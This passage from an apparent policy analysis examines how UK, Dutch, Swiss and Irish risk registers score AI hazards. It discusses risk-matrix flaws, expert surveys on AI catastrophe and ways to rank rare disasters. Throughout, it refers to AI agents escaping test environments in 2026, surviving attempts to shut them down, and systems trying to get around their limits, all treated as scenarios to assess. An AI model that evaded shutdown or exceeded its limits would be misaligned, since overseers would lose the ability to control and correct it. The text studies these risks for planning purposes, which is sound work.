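| 0.1% and 60% | 30% | 5 | 2.4% | 3 |

The arithmetic mean makes sense for someone who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right. The geometric mean makes more sense for someone who thinks experts tend to be wrong by some multiple, and are as likely to guess ten times too high as ten times too low.

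The choice of mean also affects whose opinion counts. In the second row, the sceptics have cut their estimate by a factor of a thousand, which hardly moves the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean by two scores. In the third row, the worried camp has doubled its estimate, which raises the arithmetic score but leaves the geometric one unchanged.

In the first row, no expert on the panel believes either 15% or 1.7%. The experts have two incompatible ideas of how AI agents behave, perhaps because they disagree about whether an agent could survive a determined effort to shut it down. A reader who saw a score of 3 or 4 would probably miss this and assume the experts were moderately concerned. A planner could do more with the disagreement than with the average, because researchers might be able to test who is right.

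### Two thousand deaths or ten million

With 2,000 deaths and £20 billion of damage, the scenario gets a 5 on both indicators, although outsiders cannot calculate its overall impact score.

Because the scale stops at 5, the scenario would get the same score for deaths even if the agents killed 10 million people. This cap can make a much larger risk look smaller. A 3% chance of 2,000 deaths scores 3 for likelihood, and a 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths scores 1. If deaths alone set the impact score, both risks appear in the top row of the matrix, with the second two columns further left. But the expected number of deaths is 60 for the first risk and 10,000 for the second.

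The scores also focus mainly on harm within the UK, even for risks that arise abroad. If escaped agents killed 100 people in Britain and a million elsewhere, the deaths indicator would probably be a 3. Officials score international effects separately, through matters such as migration and the UK's relations with other countries. This focus on domestic harm is reasonable for a national planning document, but it suits AI agents badly because they can easily cross borders.

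### The discarded tail

So far the scenario has had a fixed number of deaths, but the owner would have to choose that number from a range of possible outcomes. Suppose loss-of-control incidents come in three sizes.

| Deaths | Share of incidents | Contribution to average deaths per incident |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 90% | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 9% | 9,000 |
| 10 million | 1% | 100,000 |

The reasonable worst case excludes highly unlikely variations. If the owner leaves out only the rarest kind of incident, the assessment omits about 90% of the expected deaths, and it omits more than 98% if the owner also leaves out the middle kind.

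It isn't clear how unlikely a variation must be before officials exclude it. The 2023 register's likelihood scale defines "highly unlikely" as 5–25%, which would rule out the 100,000-death version, but officials may well use the phrase more loosely when choosing scenarios.

Guidance for the earlier NSRA, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry published, also required owners to choose a "challenging yet plausible" scenario and base it on suitable evidence, such as intelligence reports, accurate datasets or historical precedent. An owner could combine the agent escapes of 2026 with what is known about long power cuts to support the 2,000-death version, but would have only theoretical arguments for the 10-million-death version.

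The rule keeps emergency planning proportionate, since a local resilience forum cannot do much to prepare for a scenario in which millions die and the authorities never regain control. But a minister deciding how much to spend on AI safety research, or whether to restrict a dangerous model, needs to know about the worst outcomes even if no hospital can prepare for them.

### Cox's theorem

Some of these difficulties would affect any risk on a grid. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of the format and noted that little research had rigorously tested whether it improved decisions. Cox defined the size of a risk as its likelihood multiplied by its impact, and asked when the colours on a matrix would agree with that number. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the three conditions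 Cox proposed:

- Weak consistency: every risk in a red cell is larger than every risk in a green cell.
- Betweenness: a small rise in likelihood and impact cannot move a risk straight from green to red.
- Consistent colouring: risks of equal size have the same colour.

No matrix can fully meet the third condition. A line joining risks of equal size slopes down across the grid, but cell edges are horizontal and vertical, so the line always cuts through cells. Cox therefore applied this condition only to the red and green cells.

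Weak consistency alone means that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one, so a matrix needs at least three colours. It also rules out red cells in the bottom row and the left-hand column. If a matrix meets all three conditions, that row and column must be entirely green, and the second row and second column cannot contain any red, so a three-by-three matrix can have only one red cell.

Cox's argument about the left-hand column applies to the UK grid, because the UK's lowest likelihood band, "below 0.2%", goes down to zero. The top-left cell covers a one-in-a-billion chance of 2,000 deaths, so colouring it red would break weak consistency. It also covers a 0.1% chance of 10 million deaths, so no single colour suits both risks. An unlikely AI catastrophe would fall in this cell. The argument about the bottom row does not apply, because the lowest band for deaths starts at one, not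 zero.

### Compression and reversal

Another problem, which Cox called "range compression", is that very different risks get the same rating. The UK cell for a likelihood of 5–25% and 201–1,000 deaths covers expected losses from about 10 to 250 deaths, a 25-fold range. The top row has no upper limit on deaths.

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. In this example, deaths alone set the impact score.

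| | Chance in five years | Deaths | Likelihood score | Impact score | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 4.9% | 950 | 3 | 4 | 47 |
| Risk B | 5.1% | 201 | 4 | 4 | 10 |

Risk B looks worse on the grid, although A would kill more than four times as many people on average. In a comment on the Eight to Late article, Glen Alleman, who worked on a crewed spaceflight programme, objected to Cox's starting point, arguing that people cannot simply multiply likelihood and impact because both are ranges of possible values. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but this example does not depend on multiplication. A is almost exactly as likely as B and far deadlier, so nearly any sensible method would rank A higher.

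Cox estimated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The UK format probably does better, because readers see two scores for each risk and not just a colour. The 71 labels in the 2023 matrix make 2,485 pairs, of which only 126 (5%) share a cell. Pairs in different cells can still be in the wrong order, as A and B are.

Matrices perform worst when the more likely risks are less harmful. Cox found that in such cases a matrix can rank risks less accurately than random guessing. The three sizes of AI incident described above follow this pattern, as do many natural hazards.

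Later critics have added to the list. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) identifies 24 problems, including ambiguity and the neglect of uncertainty, and recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. A review in the petroleum industry magazine JPT selected 30 papers that used matrices as a best practice, from 407 published since 2000, and discussed deficiencies such as "centering bias", the tendency to avoid the ends of a scale. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites an analysis in which 75% of responses on five-point scales were a 3 or a 4.

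On the UK's 2023 matrix, 43 of the 71 labels (61%) have an impact of 3 or 4. That could reflect the same habit, but the government also leaves out risks too small to matter nationally, which would leave fewer labels in the low-impact rows anyway.

Quantitative methods would fix compression and most reversals, since a department could publish "4.9%" and "950 deaths" instead of two scores. They would not help much with the invented panel, because someone would still have to turn 0.1% and 30% into one probability. A decimal point might also make the answer look more reliable than it was.

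### How people read a matrix

*How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested the format on 2,699 members of the British public, using the UK register's likelihood bands. In the first of two online experiments, each participant saw two hypothetical flood risks in a standard matrix, a matrix with square cells, a matrix whose cells grew towards the top right, or a short paragraph of text.

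The researchers then asked 18 questions that required people to compare risks and understand that each step on the scale multiplied the value. The average scores were all close together and below 50%.

| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.6 |
| Square cells | 7.2 |
| Growing cells | 7.8 |
| Text only | 7.2 |

Only the growing cells did significantly better than text, and the benefit was small. People found simpler tasks, such as reading off the likelihood of a single risk, much easier.

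In the second experiment, the researchers changed the labels on the scales. Some people saw the usual 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625, to show the fivefold steps. The average score rose from 7.6 to 10.4. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions that people could answer from the new labels alone.

The UK's 2023 matrix has cells that grow in size, which is the less beneficial of the two changes, but it still labels likelihood and impact from 1 to 5. With labels that rise to 625, the AI scenario's likelihood would score 5 over two years, 25 over five and 625 over ten, making the growth much harder to miss. Impact would still be capped, because 2,000 deaths and 10 million deaths would both score 625. Sutherland and colleagues also acknowledged that such specific numbers could make a rough estimate look precise.

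The participants saw one or two risks at a time, whereas the full UK matrix has about 70 labels. Most had no experience with matrices, unlike many of the register's users. Those familiar with the format did comparatively well with the standard version, although they were a small group.

Defenders of matrices say critics expect too much of them. Julian Talbot (2018), a writer on risk management, argued that they keep workshops focused and prompt discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating itself. Talbot accepted that inexperienced or biased users can produce misleading results, and agreed with Cox's advice to use matrices "with caution" and explain the judgements behind them.

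This defence applies well to AI. An owner who tried to score the invented scenario would have to ask who could switch the agents off, how the hazard might grow and why the specialists disagreed. These are useful questions for a government to discuss. But people who read only the published register see the rating and not the discussion, so they benefit only if officials also publish the reasons and the disagreements.

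### What 272 experts estimated

Real judgements from a large expert elicitation on AI risks, published in June 2026, can replace the invented probabilities. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries. The core team was based at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them all.

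The survey covered 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to weapons. Experts rated severity only for risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people assessed each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. They did this once for a "business as usual" future and once for a future in which governments and companies took "pragmatic and cost-effective" steps to reduce the risks.

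The top level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, at least $100 billion in losses, or an equivalent harm of another kind, such as the global collapse of democracy. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot test because some risks, such as cybercrime, already cost more than that each year. The UK's top score for economic cost starts at a similar level, tens of billions of pounds.

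The table shows the panel's average estimate of the chance of a catastrophe for the five risks with the highest average severity, and for AI misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. Misalignment is the closest of the 24 risks to active loss of control.

| Risk | Business as usual | With mitigations | UK likelihood score in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% | 4 |
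| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% | 4 |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% | 4 |
| AI misalignment | about 17% | 9% | 4 |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% | 4 |
| False information | 12.8% | 5–10% | 4 |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With mitigations, five were still above 10%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%.

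On the UK grid, every risk in the second future would score 4 for likelihood, since the estimates run from 5% to 12%. If a catastrophe scored 5 for impact, all 24 risks would share one cell with the pandemic. The matrix could not show which AI risk was most urgent, or the value of the mitigations, which nearly halve the estimate for misalignment without changing its score.

The conversion is approximate because the survey counted harm worldwide, while the UK mostly counts harm at home. If a million deaths were spread evenly across the world's population, about 8,000 would be in the UK, which still scores 5. But the UK has roughly 3% of the world economy, so its proportional share of a $100 billion loss would be about $3 billion, which scores 4.

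The time horizon is a problem here too, because weapons and cyber attacks are malicious risks, which are assessed over two years. If the hazard is steady, a 21% chance over five years is about 9% over two, which still scores 4. If the hazard doubles each year, the two-year chance is only about 2%, which scores 3. The panel's answer could therefore lead to either score, depending on how fast the hazard is assumed to grow, which the survey did not cover.

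### How much weight the estimates can bear

These probabilities are very high, and there are good reasons to doubt them. Saeri and colleagues warned that the averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. They recruited specialists in AI risk, not people with a record of accurate forecasting, and some participants put themselves forward. The participants may therefore be more worried about AI than AI experts in general.

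Forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, from 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for a far worse outcome, such as 800 million deaths. Those estimates would score 1 or 2 in the UK. The researchers thought their results were within a factor of ten of those on forecasting platforms. If a 20% estimate were ten times too high, the true figure would be 2%, which scores 3.

The definition of catastrophe also covers both a $100 billion cyber attack and a million deaths, and experts may have had in mind the threshold that is easier to reach. Readers therefore cannot treat the 17% for misalignment as the chance that AI kills a million people.

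Even the lowest estimates may be too high. One of the 24 risks was harm to AI systems themselves, which the severity scale did not cover, and several experts said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Its estimated chance of catastrophe was still above 5%. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box, which would raise the estimates for the least likely outcomes.

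If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The researchers cautioned against this kind of inference because they had not asked about the combined probability and the risks are probably connected.

After the Delphi rounds, experts still differed sharply on the probability of catastrophe, although average severity ratings were close together. They disagreed more about risks with no past record, including misalignment and dangerous capabilities. When each expert chose their three biggest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of lists.

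The published ranges can hide disagreement among the experts. The 95% interval for dangerous capabilities, 16.9% to 26.4%, shows how precisely the survey measured the panel's average, not how widely individual answers varied. If half of 120 experts answered 0.1% and the other half 30%, a standard calculation would give an average of 15% and an interval of about 12% to 18%, which would contain none of their answers. An official who used such an interval to draw uncertainty lines would make a divided panel look fairly united.

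The panel finished its work in November 2025, before agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. Some experts might now give higher estimates, while others might feel reassured that the incidents did limited damage. Repeating the survey would show whether the evidence had brought the two sides closer together. The UK government could also find this out by questioning its own panel each year.

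### What uncertainty lines can fix

An official scoring the loss-of-control scenario could draw long uncertainty lines around the dot, like those for the digital outage in the 2026 register, which would help with some of the problems above.

| Problem | Would the lines help? |
|---|---|
| Little evidence about the hazard within the horizon | Yes |
| Two risks just either side of a band's edge | Yes, if the lines cross the edge |
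| Experts in two camps | Partly, by showing the extremes but not the empty middle |
| Malicious act or accident | No, the owner has to choose first |
| Danger that grows after the horizon | No |
| Deaths far above 1,000 | No, the lines stop at the edge of the grid |
| Rare but far worse outcomes | No, if the owner has already excluded them |

Even where lines help, readers may not know how to interpret them. HM Government explained in the 2023 register that the lines represent uncertainty, but not how much uncertainty they should cover. An owner could draw them around the most plausible values or around everything conceivable. Sutherland and colleagues did not test uncertainty lines, and listed how to display uncertainty as a subject for future research.

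Officials could address several of the remaining problems by plotting more than one dot. If the panel is divided, they could plot a dot for each camp and add a sentence on why the camps disagree. For the three sizes of incident, they could plot the chance of at least 2,000, at least 100,000 and at least 10 million deaths. If the five-year chance of any incident is 3%, those chances are 3%, 0.3% and 0.03%, which score 3, 2 and 1 for likelihood.

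If deaths set the impact score, all three dots would be in the top row of the present grid, and the deadliest version would look the least important because its dot is furthest left. If the impact scale continued in fivefold steps, the dots would be at impact scores of 5, 7 and 10, and readers could see that the rarest version also has the largest expected loss.

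## How the Dutch, Swiss and Irish registers handle AI

Several problems with the invented AI scenario come from choices that the UK made and other governments did not. Dutch analysts score attacks and accidents on the same scale. Swiss officials measure damage on a scale that extends well beyond the UK's, and they rate deliberate acts by plausibility rather than probability. The Irish government publishes an unscored list of strategic risks alongside a scored assessment for emergency planners.

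### The Netherlands: attacks and accidents on one scale

The Dutch government gets its national risk assessment from the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid (National Network of Safety and Security Analysts), a group of seven organisations that includes a public health institute, a foreign policy institute and both intelligence services. The latest full edition, *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), covers more than sixty scenarios in nine themes, from infectious diseases to cyber threats.

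At mostly online meetings in January and February 2022, experts rated each scenario's likelihood in five steps from very unlikely to very likely, and its impact in five steps from limited to catastrophic. Impact meant damage to six national security interests: territorial, physical, economic and ecological security, social and political stability, and the international legal order. The method is the same for attacks and accidents, so a Dutch analyst could score an incident involving escaped AI agents without first deciding, as a UK risk owner must, whether it was an attack or a technical fault.

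The Dutch analysts ranked threats by likelihood, by impact and by both together, and left the choice between these rankings to whoever writes the national security strategy. A flood from the sea and a new pandemic like Covid-19 had the highest impact. The top nine for likelihood and impact combined included a Russian campaign of hybrid operations and an attack on a cloud provider. The analysts suggested preparing for the most likely threats and trying to lower the chance of the most damaging ones. This approach would help with an AI catastrophe whose likelihood is low and disputed, because such a risk could come first on the Dutch impact list even though it looks unimportant on the UK grid.

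The likelihood scale works less well for common threats. The experts gave the top score to relatively many scenarios, including wildfires, a flu epidemic and collateral damage from cyber attacks. If AI made that kind of cyber damage much more frequent, the scenario's likelihood score could not rise.

The Dutch format also has room for threats that do not fit a scenario. The method has a category for wild cards, and in reports on each theme the analysts discussed "sluimerende dreigingen", or slumbering threats, alongside the scored scenarios. Readers can therefore find slow and sudden threats to the same interest in one place, whereas the UK moved its chronic risks into a separate publication.

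### AI in the Dutch documents

AI is not one of the nine themes or one of the four cross-cutting subjects (hybrid threats, climate change, the energy transition and tensions in society). The analysts did give digitalisation a more explicit place in the method than before. AI's low profile is not surprising, because the experts had finished scoring months before ChatGPT's release.

The Dutch government's *Internationale veiligheidsstrategie 2026-2030* (2026) confirmed in June 2026 that the security strategy for 2023–2029 and the risk analysis behind it remained the government-wide framework. The Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid's *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024) provides an update on wider developments, which the government uses to adjust how it carries out the strategy. But the strategy's scored scenarios still reflect what experts thought in early 2022.

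The main Dutch assessment of AI came from the general and military intelligence services (AIVD and MIVD) and the national coordinator for counterterrorism and security (NCTV). Their 2024 report, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"), mainly treated AI as something that makes other threats worse.

The services organised their analysis around the six national security interests, according to the minister's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2024). The analysis of territorial security covered AI in warfare and hackers' use of language models. The analysis of economic security covered dependence on large technology companies and on the countries that supply AI. Four British MPs later asked for a UK register entry on a similar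 dependence.

Using the same six interests makes the AI analysis easier to combine with the scored scenarios. For example, experts could assess whether the findings on language models change the likelihood of the cloud attack. But someone has to reconvene the experts to do this, whereas UK risk owners now have to consider AI at every update.

Researchers were questioning the Dutch method long before AI became a concern. In *How Solid Is the Dutch (and the British) National Risk Assessment*, Vlek (2013) examined it using decision theory, the study of how people should choose when outcomes are uncertain. Vlek described the Netherlands and the UK as the leaders in national risk assessment since 2007, and noted that more than 100 Dutch and British provinces or counties had regional versions. Vlek evaluated the method in stages, starting with how analysts develop scenarios. This stage is decisive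 for AI, because careful scoring cannot make up for a missing scenario.

### Switzerland: frequency and francs

The Swiss Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS in German) updates its national risk analysis every five years. The latest edition appeared in February 2026. According to its *Bericht zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026), about 265 experts helped assess 44 hazards. Only 6% of them came from science, 26% came from business, and the rest were public officials.

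For each hazard, Swiss officials outline a "considerable", a "large" and an "extreme" scenario, but score only the large one. The BABS's *Methode zur nationalen Risikoanalyse* (2026) describes the large scenario as serious but plausible, and the extreme one as only just conceivable. This partly provides the range of scenarios that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry wanted, because readers can see what a worse event might look like even though it has no score.

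Experts estimate the damage on 12 indicators, and officials convert all of it into Swiss francs. A death counts as 7.4 million francs, a day without drinking water as 500 francs per person, and a year of damage to a square kilometre of ecosystem as 330,000 francs. They plot the total on a logarithmic axis that runs to 1,000 billion francs.

This avoids the cap on the UK's impact scale. The deaths alone would come to 14.8 billion francs for an AI incident that killed 2,000 people and 740 billion for one that killed 100,000, so the two dots would be far apart.

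The scale has a limit for harms that officials cannot count. For loss of trust in the state, the top class is a permanent collapse in which local groups run public life and vigilantes appear. Officials value this at 87 billion francs, about as much as 11,800 deaths. If people permanently lost control of powerful AI systems, much of the harm could be of this kind, and the total would depend on that figure, which nobody chose with AI in mind. BABS acknowledges that the conversion rates reflect social preferences and can strongly affect the results.

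For accidents and natural hazards, the other axis shows frequency, as "once in so many years". Officials now also publish a chart of expected damage per year, which is frequency multiplied by damage.

| Scenario | Approximate frequency | Damage in francs | Expected damage per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | Once in 30 years | 100–300 billion | 8.8 billion |
| Power cut | Once in 30 years | 3–10 billion | 260 million |
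| Earthquake | Once in 1,200 years | 100–300 billion | 130 million |

Readers of this chart are less likely to make the ranking errors that Cox described, because they can see the product directly. The earthquake is rare, but it still ranks eighth among the accidental and natural risks.

AI fits the frequency axis badly, because a frequency suggests a steady rate. In the invented example where the hazard doubles every year, the chance of an incident is about one in 1,000 in the first year, which falls in the fifth of the eight Swiss frequency classes. Over ten years the chance is 64%, which falls in the eighth. If the incident killed 2,000 people in Switzerland, the expected damage from deaths would be about 15 million francs in the first year, far below the figure for the earthquake. Averaged over the ten years, it would be about 1.5 billion francs a year, well above the figure for the power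 cut.

The class descriptions also depend on precedent. The lowest class, below 0.033% in ten years, is for events that have happened only in isolated cases worldwide, if at all. An expert who relied on this wording would put any unprecedented AI disaster there, however fast the technology was changing. Experts can give a number instead, but the wording would tend to lower their estimates.

### Plausibility instead of probability

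For the 11 deliberate events on its list, such as a cyber attack or the release of smallpox, BABS has experts rate each scenario's plausibility on an index from 1 to 5 in half-point steps. It does not estimate a probability because, it argues, attackers are unpredictable, threats change quickly and there are usually too few cases for statistics.

The index is the average of two ratings, each of which combines two indicators. The first rating covers the attackers' intent and capabilities, based on intelligence and past events anywhere in the world, including foiled attacks. The second covers feasibility, both technical (equipment, materials and knowledge) and operational (people, money, training and organisation). Experts then review the result.

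If AI made an attack more feasible, this system would show the change more clearly than the UK's likelihood bands, which can leave a score unchanged even when the chance triples. Suppose experts rate a toxin attack at 3 for intent and 2 for feasibility, which gives an index of 2.5, or "partly plausible". If AI supplied enough of the missing knowledge and labour to raise feasibility to 4, the index would rise to 3.5, or "fairly plausible". The experts could also explain which rating had changed and why.

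An AI agent that escapes by itself is harder to rate, but most of the indicators still work.

| Swiss indicator | Could experts rate an escaped AI agent? |
|---|---|
| Intelligence on intent | With difficulty, as there may be no attacker to watch |
| Past events, including foiled ones | Yes, using the escapes of 2026 and any near misses |
| Technical feasibility | Partly, from tests of what current systems can do |
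| Operational feasibility | Partly, from how much computing power, money and human help an agent would need |

The Swiss have already adapted the intent indicator for civil unrest, which has no clear attacker. The federal police look for signs of a collective intention in the population. For cyber attacks, the national cyber security office takes over from the intelligence service. Adapting the indicator for AI could mean replacing intent with evidence of how often systems try to get around their limits.

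The indicator for past events has the opposite effect, because an attack that nobody has tried gets a low rating even if it has just become easy. But feasibility counts for half of the index, so past events have less influence there than in the frequency classes.

Averaging also hides differences between threats. A determined attacker's almost impossible plan (intent 5, feasibility 1) gets the same index, 3, as an easy plan that nobody is known to want to carry out (intent 1, feasibility 5). The first calls for police work and the second for better safeguards. Publishing the two ratings separately would solve this and would be especially useful for AI, where feasibility may change much faster than intent.

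Plausibility is also only a relative measure. The Swiss classes describe how easily experts can imagine an event "in comparison with other scenarios", and the index has no time horizon. Officials therefore cannot multiply plausibility by damage to get an expected loss. They plot deliberate events on a separate matrix and warn readers not to compare plausibility on that matrix with frequency on the other. A minister could see that a cyber attack was rated more plausible than a smallpox attack, but not whether either was more likely than an earthquake.

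Plausibility is the better choice for AI misuse if officials mainly want to track how the threat is changing, because they can collect evidence for it and do not have to guess a percentage. It would also work for loss of control if officials replaced the intent indicator. But it is a poor basis for dividing money between AI and other dangers, because that eventually requires judging how probable each one is.

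### Swiss estimates and disagreement

The Swiss combine expert opinions in workshops of 6 to 25 people, one for each scenario. Participants first write down their own estimates, so that they do not influence one another, and then those with the lowest and highest figures explain their reasons. The group tries to agree on a value. If it cannot, the organisers use a middle value, such as the median.

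For the invented panel split into two camps, the median would hide the split just as the arithmetic mean does. But the experts would have had to explain their reasoning to each other, and might have discovered that they were imagining different kinds of incident.

During the workshop, staff enter the estimates in a spreadsheet that shows the mean, median, minimum and maximum, so it already contains the data needed to draw uncertainty lines. But BABS keeps the individual estimates internal and plots each risk as a single point. Where the experts have chosen only a class, it uses the middle of that class. As on the UK's main matrix, a number based on long flood records looks the same as one based on a few opinions.

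BABS acknowledges this weakness in the risk report, writing that showing and communicating uncertainty remains a challenge and that it should look into a more detailed way of presenting it. The next edition is due around 2030. Publishing the minimum and maximum from each workshop would take little extra work, although some experts might be less frank if they knew outsiders would see how much they disagreed.

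A final set of workshops compares all the hazards and corrects odd results. For the 2025 analysis, these workshops could move a score by no more than one rating unit, which prevented large changes without enough evidence. This limit is sensible for floods, but if a technology has changed a great deal since the earlier workshops, it could leave the score out of date at publication.

### Where the Swiss put AI

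None of the 44 Swiss hazards is an AI incident. In the report's outlook, BABS discusses AI as part of "convergent technologies", meaning combinations of AI, robotics and biotechnology. BABS says these technologies "open up opportunities, but also carry considerable risks". For example, automation in critical infrastructure can make a power grid more resilient but also more exposed to a system-wide failure or a cyber attack.

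Switzerland therefore treats AI as a trend that changes other risks. *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024), a study by the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zurich, has a chapter on AI and big data. BABS uses the study when it draws up its catalogue of hazards, from which officials choose the ones they will analyse in depth.

The selection rules do not require an event to have happened before. A hazard qualifies if it has caused a disaster in Switzerland, if it has done great damage abroad and could happen in Switzerland, or if it has the potential to cause a disaster. The list includes a 20-metre meteoroid exploding over a populated area and an attack with a radioactive "dirty bomb". BABS says it has no experience or statistics for the dirty bomb and relies on expert judgement.

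In 2025 the Swiss dropped from their list a scenario in which a data centre fails completely and loses all its data. The responsible office thought that cloud services had made the scenario outdated and that it mattered less for civil protection than other hazards. A few months after the Swiss report came out, the UK added its entry for a mass digital outage. The two decisions are compatible, because cloud services make the loss of one building less serious and a fault in widely shared software more serious. They also show that technology scenarios have to be specific and can date quickly, so an AI scenario written in 2026 might not last until the next Swiss edition.

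### Ireland's two assessments

Ireland has two documents called the National Risk Assessment, according to the OECD's *Country case study Ireland*. The Department of Defence produces one every three years for emergency planning. The office of the Taoiseach, Ireland's prime minister, produces the other, subtitled *Overview of Strategic Risks*. It has come out almost every year since 2014 and is based on horizon scanning, the search for early signs of future problems.

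Irish officials rate some dangers by likelihood and impact. *‘Mass influx’ of refugees due to European war seen as potential risk* (The Irish Times, 2024) quotes an official document that rated one event as moderately likely but with a "very high impact". In a worst case described in the document, attackers hit both gas pipelines from Britain. Ireland had no gas storage of its own and got most of its gas from a single source in Scotland, according to the document. Knowing about these vulnerabilities would help a planner however likely an attack was. Officials could similarly find out how many hospitals or banks depend on AI agents from the same company.

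AI appears under its own name in the strategic list, the Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024). The entry, "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies", comes first among five technological risks. The others are energy security, digital exclusion, cybersecurity and data, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The list also includes housing, migration and Ireland's loss of competitiveness, so it is much broader than an emergency register.

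The previous edition of Ireland's National Risk Assessment already included AI. Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023) covered that edition in August 2023, the same month the UK published its first entry on AI. Irish officials had consulted the public on their draft between December 2022 and February 2023, just after the release of ChatGPT. They could discuss AI in that edition without first agreeing on a scenario or a score.

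Their concerns were mostly social. Ní Aodha reported in *AI could displace jobs and undermine social cohesion, report warns* that officials thought AI could reshape jobs, and that people could use it to create conspiracy theories that cause political instability. The UK's first entry similarly emphasised misinformation and the economy.

The list also covers a longer period than a scored register. The Department of the Taoiseach's *National Risk Assessment 2023* covers 25 risks over "the short, medium and long term". Officials can therefore include a danger 15 years away without estimating how likely it is in the next two or five, but readers cannot tell which of the 25 risks are urgent.

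One aim of the list is to guard against "group think". According to Ní Aodha, officials said they had highlighted Brexit in 2014 and housing in 2015. The Brexit warning came two years before the referendum and was useful without a probability. But a list of 25 broad risks will usually include something close to whatever happens next. Two successes do not show that officials can tell serious risks from minor ones, and that ability is hard to check without scores.

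### AI as a risk of its own

AI has its own heading in the Irish strategic list and in the UK's Chronic Risks Analysis, neither of which gives scores. It is not among the 44 scored Swiss hazards or the nine Dutch themes. Governments may leave AI out of scored assessments because they cannot estimate its probability, but these omissions alone do not show that.

The Swiss case counts against that explanation. BABS has a scale designed for events without statistics, and it scores a dirty bomb on expert judgement alone, so a lack of data would not have stopped it from rating an AI incident. A likelier reason is that officials see AI as a technology that affects many emergencies rather than an emergency in itself. They treat climate change the same way, putting heatwaves and droughts on the matrix and warming in the chapter on trends. This was a reasonable view when the Swiss workshops began in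 2023. Since AI agents escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026, officials have had a specific kind of incident to write a scenario about, and BABS could rate it with only small changes to its format.

| Document | Horizon | Scale | How it treats uncertainty | Place of AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, National Risk Register 2026 | Two years for malicious risks, five for others | Likelihood and impact, each 1–5 | Lines around the dot on each risk's page | Chronic risk, off the matrix; a driver of acute risks |
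| Netherlands, government-wide analysis 2022 | "The coming years" | Likelihood and impact, five steps each | Slumbering threats and wild cards alongside scored scenarios | Not one of the nine themes; a driver of other threats in a separate 2024 analysis |
| Switzerland, national risk analysis 2025 | Frequency in years, also given as a ten-year probability; none for plausibility | Frequency or plausibility against damage in francs | Single points; the range of estimates stays internal | Not one of the 44 hazards; a trend that affects them |
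| Ireland, strategic risks 2024 | Short, medium and long term | None | Discussion in words | A risk of its own, grouped with other advanced technologies |

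## Two attempts to rank AI beside other global catastrophes

None of the four national registers gives AI a score, so a minister cannot use them to decide whether AI deserves more attention than nuclear war or a giant volcanic eruption. Two works offer ways to make such comparisons. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson showed how to rank very rare catastrophes beside ordinary emergencies by their expected deaths. In *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, a RAND report for the US government, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) compared AI with five other global threats but declined to give it a probability.

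### Six invented risks

Boyd and Wilson (2022), in *Assumptions, uncertainty, and catastrophic/existential risk*, found two main faults in national risk assessments: officials do not explain or justify some of their most important assumptions, and they leave out almost all the largest risks. The study appeared in *Risk Analysis* in March 2023.

To demonstrate the first fault, Boyd and Wilson invented six risks, A to F, with different probabilities and consequences. They ranked them by expected deaths and varied four assumptions:

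- the scenario (a challenging one or the worst case)
- the time horizon (one year or 50 years)
- the discount rate, which reduces the weight of future harm (0% or 3% a year)
- the decision rule, meaning the principle that turns the estimates into a ranking

The order of the risks changed in seven of the eight analyses.

A smaller invented example shows how the horizon and the discount rate can do this. One risk kills an average of 10 people every year. The other kills nobody for 25 years and then an average of 25 people a year.

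| Assumptions | Deaths from the steady risk | Deaths from the later risk |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10 | 0 |
| 50 years, no discounting | 500 | 625 |
| 50 years, discounted at 3% a year | 257 | 208 |

The later risk ranks higher only if the assessor looks 50 years ahead and does not discount future deaths. If both risks were constant, changing the horizon or the discount rate would scale both totals equally and leave their ranking unchanged. The choice of horizon and discount rate therefore matters most for risks that change over time, such as an AI hazard that doubles every year.

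The choice of scenario can matter even more. In the earlier example with three sizes of AI incident, suppose the chance of any incident in five years is 3%. The 2,000-death version has a 2.7% chance and 54 expected deaths, while the 10-million-death version has a 0.03% chance and 3,000 expected deaths. An official who scored only one of them could rank AI well below or well above a risk with 500 expected deaths.

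The three Dutch rankings show the effect of the decision rule, because the order of the threats depends on which ranking a reader uses.

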